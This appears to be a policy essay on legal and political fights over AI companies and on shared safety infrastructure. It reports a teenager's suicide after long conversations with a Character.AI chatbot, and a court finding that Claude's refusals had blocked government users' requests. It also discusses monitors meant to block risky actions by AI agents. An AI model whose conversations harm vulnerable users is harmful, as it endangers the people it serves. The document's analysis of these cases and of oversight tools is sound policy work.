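Lawsuits over harm to users can threaten a company's reputation as well as its finances. Several families sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. One was a Florida mother who sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families.

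Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism, but in early December the company said the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Google had hired away the company's founders in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The ban on open-ended conversations drove away some of its most enthusiastic users, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT could increasingly do the same job. Any of these could have badly damaged the company even if it had never been sued.

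OpenAI, which has far more money, has faced similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later, and the claims have not visibly slowed its growth.

### Elon Musk against OpenAI

Rivals can use the courts too. OpenAI (2025) gives its version of Musk's campaign in the counterclaims it filed against him in April 2025. Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, arguing that OpenAI had broken a contract formed by its founding certificate, an email and a blog post together. He withdrew the suit without explanation that June, the day before a hearing. Two months later he filed a new case in federal court, and it grew to include claims of fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering. His company xAI joined as a plaintiff, and he added Microsoft as a defendant.

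In November 2024 Musk asked a judge for an injunction to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring and some of its other business activities. While the judge was considering the request, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's board rejected the offer four days later, and the judge refused the injunction in March 2025.

OpenAI called the offer a sham, but its board still had to treat it as real. It paid for legal and financial analyses and took briefings from senior staff. OpenAI also complained that the offer made its dealings with investors more expensive while it was trying to raise money. It was seeking damages, so it had reason to exaggerate, and it left the amount to be proved at trial. Nine days before it filed these complaints, OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, so its investors were evidently not very worried.

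Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he sought $150 billion, went to trial in the spring of 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. The verdict on 18 May therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. An appeal would have to get past the time limit before a court could consider that question.

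OpenAI won again four weeks later, when Judge Rita Lin dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused it of stealing trade secrets by recruiting xAI's engineers. The case had narrowed to a presentation that one engineer gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin found nothing to suggest OpenAI had pushed him to reveal anything confidential. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. Lin had dismissed an earlier version of the suit in February, and this time she barred xAI from trying again.

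Musk lost both cases, but he kept OpenAI in court for more than two years, and the first case made public many private documents that reporters and critics still use. If he sued partly to weaken a competitor, as OpenAI alleges, he gained something despite losing. But although he had a rival company, his case wasn't frivolous, since a judge found enough in it to send it to a jury.

Musk is not the only competitor to sue. Apple has accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets, and Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI has responded with a nearly identical allegation. Such cases are becoming an ordinary business expense for companies of this size.

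### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk's case also drew in nonprofits with much less money. In 2025 OpenAI used it to subpoena at least seven that had criticised the company, most of them over its restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can go to people who are not part of the lawsuit.

That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It was for his private messages with Californian legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, and Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He formally objected and did not hand over the messages.

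Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to get involved by filing a brief in support of Musk. He said that several groups had begun to attack the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying them and whether they were working together. He added that subpoenas are normal in litigation and that sheriff's deputies often deliver them.

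OpenAI could reasonably ask a group that had taken Musk's side in court about money, but its demands went much further and included messages to legislators about a safety bill. Those messages would reveal little about who was funding opposition to the restructuring, but they would be very useful to a company that wanted to influence the bill. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

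Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, received a subpoena too. He said that Musk had never funded the group and that OpenAI could have asked. He reported that insurers then refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Losing insurance may do more lasting damage than the legal fees, because an uninsured watchdog has to worry that a lawsuit over one sentence could bankrupt it.

Federal rules give the recipient of a subpoena some protection. The party that sends it must avoid imposing an undue burden, and a court can make that party pay the recipient's legal fees if it doesn't. But the recipient usually needs a lawyer to ask for this, which is one reason for donors to set up a shared legal defence fund in advance. Larger groups and law firms that take cases for free can also help.

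The subpoenas did not silence either group. California passed SB 53 while Calvin's dispute was unresolved, and The Midas Project made the first public accusation under that law a few months later. The publicity probably hurt OpenAI more than the documents could have helped it. But we can't observe the groups that decided to say less about OpenAI, and a subpoena would affect those groups most.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

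Governments can do much more damage than rivals, because they can punish a company first and defend the decision in court later. The clearest example began in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

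The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon asked in the autumn of 2025 for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and how Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

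| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. He threatens to label it a supply-chain risk, or else to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
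| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using two different laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspends the first designation and both February orders |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the first designation was unlawful |
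| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Losing the Pentagon as a customer would barely have hurt Anthropic, since the whole $200 million is about one day's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Hegseth's order that contractors choose between the military and Anthropic was far more dangerous, because many large American companies sell something to the military. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic told the court that the measures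 together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. She relied heavily on what officials had done at the time. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The government also accepted that Anthropic had no way to change a model once the Pentagon was using it.

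The majority in Washington thought the dispute was about a contract, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The judges said these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that this would happen during a military operation. They left it to the president and the secretary to balance such risks.

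*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a similar case against Lin's decision. It was written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military needs certainty from a supplier it depends on.

That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a poor one for forbidding a contractor to use Claude for non-military work. Retaliation explains that order much better. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower measure, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to from the headlines, although they differ on the government's motive.

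Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take up Anthropic's case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision leaves any American company open to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand.

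### What Anthropic's victory was worth

By the time Lin ruled, much of the harm was permanent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Lin's decision did not require it to move any of that work back. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The surviving designation does not require them to go that far, but a contractor that depends on the Pentagon has little reason to risk its contracts.

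But the dispute did not overwhelm Anthropic. The company raised $65 billion while it was going on, at a valuation of $965 billion, and later sold shares to the public. The appeals judges had predicted roughly this in April, when they weighed military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were right about Anthropic, but a smaller developer that earned half its revenue from defence contractors could have gone out of business between February and the first court order, four weeks later.

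Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did trade associations and 149 former judges. Dean Ball, who would soon join OpenAI, signed another brief. An advocacy group in the same position could probably find sympathetic lawyers, but it wouldn't have billions of dollars in other income to support it while it waited.

The effect on competition is more worrying. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the agreement's safety provisions were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. Other developers could see that Anthropic had lost business by keeping two restrictions, and that a rival had gained some of it. A race to the top works only if careful conduct attracts customers, and in this case the largest buyer in the country punished it.

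### A warning to investors

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that this might happen again, but it did not promise to speak out less about AI. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's share-sale filing warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its public positions on AI. The company said it might face investigations, enforcement that rivals in a similar position would escape, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for its staff.

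This warning, unlike many in such filings, had already come true. The filing also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls. The Commerce Department had imposed these controls on Anthropic's models in June, and the company had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against them. The government may have had good reasons for each action, but a company that had just been through the Pentagon dispute had grounds to suspect otherwise. That suspicion alone could make a more timid company stop advocating for safety laws.

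Anthropic also warns in the filing that the Pentagon dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts decide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

This weakens the argument that safety advocates should build a frontier company to influence policy. The company gives them more influence, but it also gives an unfriendly government more ways to punish them for using it. A think tank has no export licences or military contractors to lose, but a government could threaten its tax exemption, so independence from commerce protects it only partly.

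### Can campaigners use the courts themselves?

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

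The suit has a big advantage over asking a single company to stop, because an order against all five would leave none of them at a disadvantage to the others, much like the common rule in Gan's model. Such an order wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but neither would most of the laws that campaigners are trying to pass.

Winning such an order will be very hard. California's unfair competition law lets private groups ask a court to stop an unfair practice only if they have lost money or property because of it. Under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, a nonprofit may be able to show this with staff time it spent responding to the practice. Objecting would be awkward for OpenAI, since it used the same law against Musk in 2025 and counted its employees' diverted time among its losses.

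The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge to decide which models are too dangerous to build. Californian courts can refuse to hear unfair competition claims that would require them to set complicated economic policy. The judges in Washington who upheld Anthropic's designation applied a different law, but they were also inclined to leave difficult judgements about risk to elected officials. A judge in San Francisco might well say that Congress and the state legislature are considering this question.

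Courts are also much better at dealing with harm that has already happened. The authors could point to copied books and the families to a death, but nobody can yet point to a catastrophe. A lawsuit after one might be useless, because the company would be unable to pay and many of the plaintiffs might be dead. The money can run out even after ordinary harm. People with claims against Character.AI may have to share whatever is left from a $32 million sale with the company's other creditors.

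Smaller cases have had mixed results. Tech Policy Press argues that fines and settlements have failed to change the industry's incentives. The copyright case supports this, since Anthropic destroyed its pirated datasets but kept its models and grew faster than ever. OpenAI and Character.AI did change their products after families sued, though regulators and the press were also pressuring them. Those changes were fairly cheap and dealt with a specific harm, while stopping frontier development would be expensive and broader in scope.

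A suit can be useful without winning if it reaches discovery, because the nonprofits could then question executives under oath and obtain internal risk assessments that no disclosure law requires companies to publish. American tobacco companies defeated nearly every lawsuit by smokers for about forty years. Then internal documents emerged, state attorneys general sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion and to restrict their advertising. Forty years is far too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI before 2030, but documents that reached Congress in 2027 could still affect the bills it has to reconsider.

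The Public Citizen suit may also hurt its own cause by discouraging companies from warning about the danger. It uses executives' public warnings as evidence, so the companies that have been most open have given it the most evidence. Their lawyers will probably advise them to say less. A company that had said nothing would have avoided much of what Anthropic has faced. The Pentagon has held Anthropic's public statements against it because they were too critical, and Public Citizen has done so because the company admitted the danger while continuing to build.

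Narrower cases look more promising, because a court can enforce a particular promise or a rule about charities without deciding the future of AI. Private groups often have no right to bring such cases, but state attorneys general do, and they have far more authority than a nonprofit to demand documents. The attorneys general of California and Delaware helped to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control of its business after campaigners wrote to them about the restructuring. Sending a letter costs a campaign much less than suing, and doesn't require it to disclose its own documents.

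## Is building shared infrastructure for other developers a real alternative?

Someone who wants to avoid both the lawsuits and the compute contracts can build shared infrastructure for other developers. Every frontier company can use a good tool, and its maker doesn't have to outcompete any of them. But shared infrastructure ranges from a free testing toolkit to a laboratory jointly owned by several governments, and some of it does more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

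### What there is to share

Tests are the best-established kind of shared infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as free software in May 2024. A tester writes a task and a rule for scoring it. Inspect lets the model use tools such as a command line to work on the task, and records each step so that groups can check each other's results. British taxpayers pay for Inspect through the institute, whose annual budget was about £66 million in 2025. Inspect's users include other governments' testers, the evaluator METR and some frontier developers.

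Tools that monitor a model while it works are less mature. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. A company could use it to estimate the chance of harm from each action an ordinary AI agent was about to take, and block any action above a set limit. The research could fail, because a system that can assess a very capable agent's plans may need to be about as capable as the agent.

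Technical protocols let products from different companies work together. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to outside data and software. Connecting ten models to a hundred programs could otherwise take a thousand separate connectors, but with a shared standard each model and program needs only one adapter, or 110 in all. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google soon followed. That December, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Member companies fund the foundation. By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers using the protocol.

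Companies can also tell each other about incidents and threats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and pay for it, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about attacks, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models, within the limits of competition law. Outsiders can't see what the members report, so there is little evidence of how much they share.

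Some laboratories give away whole models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the finished weights of its Olmo models along with their training data, code and intermediate versions, so researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to the data. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia promised $152 million for this work. A similar European project, OpenEuroLLM, covers 35 languages. According to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*, it includes a dozen universities and plans to open its models, software, data and evaluations.

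Governments mostly share computing power. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes a network of European hubs where people can use public supercomputers to develop AI for fields such as health and manufacturing. One hub, the LUMI AI Factory in Finland, is intended for startups, small firms, researchers and public organisations, according to its *FAQ*. EuroHPC and six countries are paying €388 million for the hub's new supercomputer, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every nine days in the first half of 2026.

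Larger public centres are mostly still plans. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" worth €30 billion, about 4 percent of the commitments Anthropic disclosed in November. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion has been committed, and the chips will still be American. The EU's €200 billion InvestAI plan also depends heavily on private money. EU officials and the companies' group both declined interviews when Communications of the ACM asked how the search for contributors was going.

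### Why developers pay too little for it

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. A published test for dangerous AI abilities fits this definition well. Suppose a test costs $10 million to make and is worth $3 million to each of six developers. Together they would gain $18 million, but none will spend $10 million to gain $3 million, and each hopes another will pay. Even if the six split the cost, they would probably fund too few tests, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who aren't developers.

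Even software that a whole industry depends on can be underfunded. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free encryption software used by a large share of the world's websites. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Large technology companies pledged millions of dollars to OpenSSL and similar projects within weeks of the news.

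The Model Context Protocol didn't need a donor because it made Anthropic's models more useful to customers, which gave the company good reason to pay for all of it. Rivals adopted it for the same reason. The shortage is worst for infrastructure that mainly benefits the public, so a donor should be suspicious of any project that companies would fund themselves.

Computing power isn't a public good in this sense, because two people can't use the same chip-hour. The case for subsidising it depends on the research it produces. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) makes this case, though it comes from Stanford HAI, a university institute that would gain from the money. The paper says that companies now publish much less, with DeepMind holding some papers back for six months, and that universities lack the compute, data and software engineers to replace the research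 that companies no longer publish.

Dean Ball made a similar argument in early 2024, two years before he joined OpenAI. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's latest chips when Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Ball thought that alignment needed as many minds as possible, and that academics who could contribute lacked the computing power to do so. He supported a federal programme called the National AI Research Resource, which its planners expected to cost $2.6 billion over six years. He opposed California's version, CalCompute, because it would favour Californian researchers and lead states to bid against each other for scarce chips.

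In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) extend the public-good argument to frontier models themselves. They expect the market to supply too few of these models because one person's use doesn't wear a model out, many products can reuse it, and it raises productivity elsewhere. This is much less convincing, because companies can easily charge for access to a model, and investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic alone by October 2026. And since no developer bears all the harm from a catastrophe, the same economics suggests the market builds stronger models too fast. The market may still give poor countries or academics too little access to the models that exist.

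### Most infrastructure also speeds up AI

The main objection to shared infrastructure is that it helps developers build stronger models. The Stanford directors' list of what open research has achieved supports this objection, perhaps more than they intended. The list includes PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks, and ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. Both made AI more capable, ImageNet largely by serving as a test. When a neural network won its annual contest by a wide margin in 2012, researchers could see which method worked, and most of the field switched to it.

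Inspect has the same problem on a smaller scale. People use it to measure skill at coding and mathematics as well as dangerous abilities, and a developer can train a model to do better on nearly any test it can run.

The earlier arithmetic for a careful new company can be adapted to a tool, whose maker doesn't have to win the race. Let *d* be the cut in a developer's risk from using the tool, *u* the chance that the winning developer uses it, and *s*, as before, the risk that faster development adds. Then:

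**change in risk = *s* − *ud***

Suppose a tool cuts a developer's risk by 2 percentage points, and developers with an 80 percent combined chance of winning use it. The tool lowers the total risk by 1.6 points, so it does good if it adds less than that by speeding up development. The careful company in the earlier example lowered the risk by 3 points through its own care, but it cost billions of dollars and intensified the race. If only the most careful developers use the tool, and they have a 40 percent chance of winning, its benefit falls to 0.8 points. A modest tool can therefore reduce the total risk more than a better one if reckless companies will use only the modest one.

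Nobody can measure *d* or *s* directly, but two questions give a rough idea of which is larger. Would a developer that cared only about profit build the infrastructure anyway? Does it help anyone notice a danger or stop a dangerous model? The table shows the answers for the main kinds of infrastructure.

| What is shared | Would a profit-seeking developer build it? | How it could help stop a danger | Likely balance |
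|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Rarely | Gives boards and regulators evidence | Favours safety |
| Monitoring tools | Partly, since customers want reliable agents | Blocks harmful actions | Probably favours safety |
| Protocols for connecting models to software | Yes | Offers one place to add permissions and records | Favours capabilities |
| Incident and threat reports | Rarely, because each prefers to hide its own failures | Lets others fix the same flaw | Strongly favours safety |
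| Open models and data | Sometimes | Lets outsiders study and retrain a model | Depends how close it is to the frontier |
| Computing power | Yes | Helps only if safety researchers get it | Depends on the conditions |

Monitoring is the hardest to classify, because a company with a good monitor may be willing to use a more dangerous AI system. In Gan's model, though, faster racing cancels only about a third of the benefit of better safety research, so monitoring would have to increase recklessness much more than that to do net harm.

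Incident reporting looks like the best value, and aviation has a tested design for it. American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially since 1976. The aviation regulator pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots would be less willing to admit mistakes to a body that could take away their licences. An AI version would need some staff, a secure database and a promise of confidentiality that companies believed. It would cost very little compared with training a model, and rivals would learn almost nothing from it about how to build one.

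Open models fall between the extremes. Ai2's models are weaker than the best commercial ones, so frontier developers learn little from them, but researchers outside those companies can use them for experiments that need the training data. A fully open model at the frontier would be riskier, because anyone could remove its safeguards and its developer couldn't recall it.

### Would a joint laboratory be another frontier company?

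Tan and colleagues want middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain to combine their existing efforts into a "Public AI Company". They base the idea on Airbus, because European governments created it when no single country's aircraft makers could compete with the American ones. Each country would choose at least one national organisation to take part, such as France's Mistral or a public supercomputing centre. The members would train the underlying models together and sell access through one service, and each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres.

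Governments could support the company by buying shares, promising to use its models in public services, or giving it public data and compute. The proposal is to start with at most four laboratories. A team of ten could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about $150,000 of computing time. Tan and colleagues also want clear milestones and a plan to shut the company down if it fails, since politics has spoiled other European projects, such as the cloud venture Gaia-X.

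For someone worried about catastrophe, this is another frontier company, but with public owners. To succeed, it would have to compete with ChatGPT and Claude, and its managers would make commercial decisions to suit customers. Tan and colleagues mention AI safety only briefly. In Gan's model, a fourth equally careful competitor raises the risk, so a public company would be justified only if it were more careful than the others. Public owners might make it more careful, but they might also be impatient for a national success.

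Airbus also took a long time to overtake Boeing. Its first airliner entered service in 1974, but it didn't deliver more planes than Boeing until 2003. More competition in airliners did passengers little harm, because regulators must approve every new type before it carries anyone. Most countries have no equivalent requirement for frontier AI systems.

The resources may exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that European and other "bridge powers" could pool enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, though they would probably need much more investment to keep up. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of them now work for American companies, however, so a new laboratory would have to persuade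 them to move. The blueprint suggests there is an opportunity in reliable AI for industries that won't use a model they can't trust. A laboratory that succeeded this way might push its rivals towards safer products, much as Anthropic hoped to.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. All three would contribute money, and the allies would also supply what the United States lacks, including Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chip factories and Canadian electricity. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and get different levels of access, but admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

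The partnership would begin with a pilot in which governments order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model, testing it thoroughly throughout. If that went well, they would invest more and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers would sell to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. After that, it could allow some inspection and make agreements with adversaries.

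Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but the argument behind them is reasonable. Several governments would have to discuss a dangerous decision before anyone took it, and a project with a clear lead would have less reason to rush.

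Belfield's partnership would be a real alternative to a frontier company only if it absorbed the other projects. In Gan's model, the risk is much lower with two competitors than with three. Until it absorbed them, the partnership would be one more large buyer of chips. Only governments, not donors or founders, can merge OpenAI with Google or stop Nvidia from selling to either, so anyone who wants this partnership has to start with political work.

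Events since 2024 have weakened the proposal. Belfield thought that almost no company would soon be able to afford frontier clusters, which would give companies a reason to join, but private investors have been willing to pay. The plan would also put the clusters on American soil and give the US government the final decisions. Allies could only object or leave, so they would need to trust it a great deal. At a Paris summit in December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

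Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of espionage. Goldstein and Salib disagree in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They propose merging a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, with funding from both governments. Each country would get its own version of every model and about half of the computing power to run it. They argue that copying a model costs nothing, so neither side could gain a decisive advantage and leaked secrets would do no harm.

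The weak point is that the joint laboratory must always be the best in the world. If either government suspected the other of hiding a stronger one, the race would resume. The laboratory would therefore have to stay ahead of every private company, even though it is supposed to let people slow down. It could avoid this only if both governments also limited their other developers.

| Proposal | Who would own or run it | Who would pay | Effect on private frontier companies |
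|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus for AI | National companies and laboratories from several middle powers | Governments and customers | Competes with them |
| US-led allied partnership | The US government, with allies and companies | All of them | Works with them, then absorbs them |
| US-China laboratory | Both governments, with a merged company | Both governments | Merges two and competes with the rest |

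Europe has started a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, says it will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be a nonprofit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

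The private money comes to €160 million a year, which would have covered less than four days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending. That is too little for the laboratory to win the race or do much to intensify it. Its stated purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. It could still do useful safety research on problems that don't need the largest models.

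Nonprofit status may not last. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, praised an earlier Franco-German plan for a frontier initiative because a nonprofit could escape the pressure to "release or perish". But under that plan, the initiative would hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". OpenAI followed roughly that path. Sam Altman said in a 2021 interview, quoted by Tan and colleagues, that OpenAI had looked for public funding before taking investors' money and found no interest.

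### How much leverage does a provider have?

Providers of shared tools usually have to choose between reaching everyone and being able to set conditions. Anyone may copy and change Inspect, so the institute can't withdraw it from a company that ignores a bad result. Similarly, Anthropic gave up sole control of its protocol to spread it more widely, because rivals would have been wary of a standard that a competitor controlled.

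A free test can gain influence if somebody else requires it. Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation founded in 1894 with support from fire insurers, tested electrical goods but had no power to ban them. Manufacturers submitted their products because insurers, and cities through their building codes, came to expect its mark. AI tests could gain influence in the same way if Congress passed one of the bills that would require independent testing. An engineer who writes good tests now would make such a law easier to enforce, but companies can ignore the tests until one passes.

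Infrastructure gives its owners much more power when it is scarce. Belfield suggests that governments could let only well-regulated developers buy the most advanced chips, since a few companies in allied countries control most of the supply. A public computing centre could similarly require its users to publish safety tests. Small companies would probably accept, but frontier developers have their own chips and wouldn't need to. Public compute therefore gives governments the most influence over small companies, which currently pose the least catastrophic risk.

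Europe's AI debate shows what it is like to depend on infrastructure that others build. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some real choice. Anton Leicht has suggested that Europe should combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra objects in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would only deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. Her warning also applies to safety tools, since a company that depends on one supplier's monitor has to accept that supplier's terms. However, a supplier with only three or four possible customers may have to accept the terms they set.

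### Does a provider need frontier expertise?

Writing good software for testers doesn't require experience of training frontier models. J.J. Allaire, who led the development of Inspect, previously founded a company that makes tools for statisticians. Running an incident database or a standards committee mostly takes legal and organisational skill.

Deciding what to test is harder, because it takes people who know how a capable model might hide an ability and who can try the test on unreleased models. The UK institute solved this by hiring from frontier companies and arranging early access to their models. In its options for European AI preparedness, the Centre for Future Generations recommends that governments pay such experts close to what industry pays. That may be expensive, since Stanford HAI cites reports that Meta offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more. But a testing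 group needs a few dozen good people, while a frontier company needs thousands, as well as chips. Expertise also goes out of date, so the group has to keep hiring or temporarily place staff in the companies.

### Is it safer from lawsuits and politics?

A testing toolkit attracts few lawsuits, because it has no customers to harm and doesn't threaten anyone's sales. A group that publishes bad results about a named company takes more risk, as The Midas Project found when insurers refused to cover it.

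Shared data is more exposed to copyright claims. A German photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that publishes lists of images for training AI, in a Hamburg court. He lost in 2024 because German law lets researchers copy material for analysis, but a similar group elsewhere might not have that protection. Publishing training data also makes it easy for authors to find their own work in it, whereas they may have to sue a secretive company to find out. Tan and colleagues report that public laboratories are especially nervous about copyright, which is one reason few people use their models.

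Providers that depend on a government are vulnerable to a change of government. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute under President Biden, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to resist what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It kept testing models, but a developer or a foreign government could no longer be sure whose interests it served. Toolkits are easier to protect because others can maintain free software after the original sponsor loses interest.

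A joint laboratory would have the same opponents as a frontier company, and some governments as well. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization in 2004 that European subsidies to Airbus were illegal, and the European Union filed its own complaint about American support for Boeing. Both sides imposed tariffs on billions of dollars of each other's goods before they agreed to a truce in 2021.

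## Can a company keep building and still slow the field?

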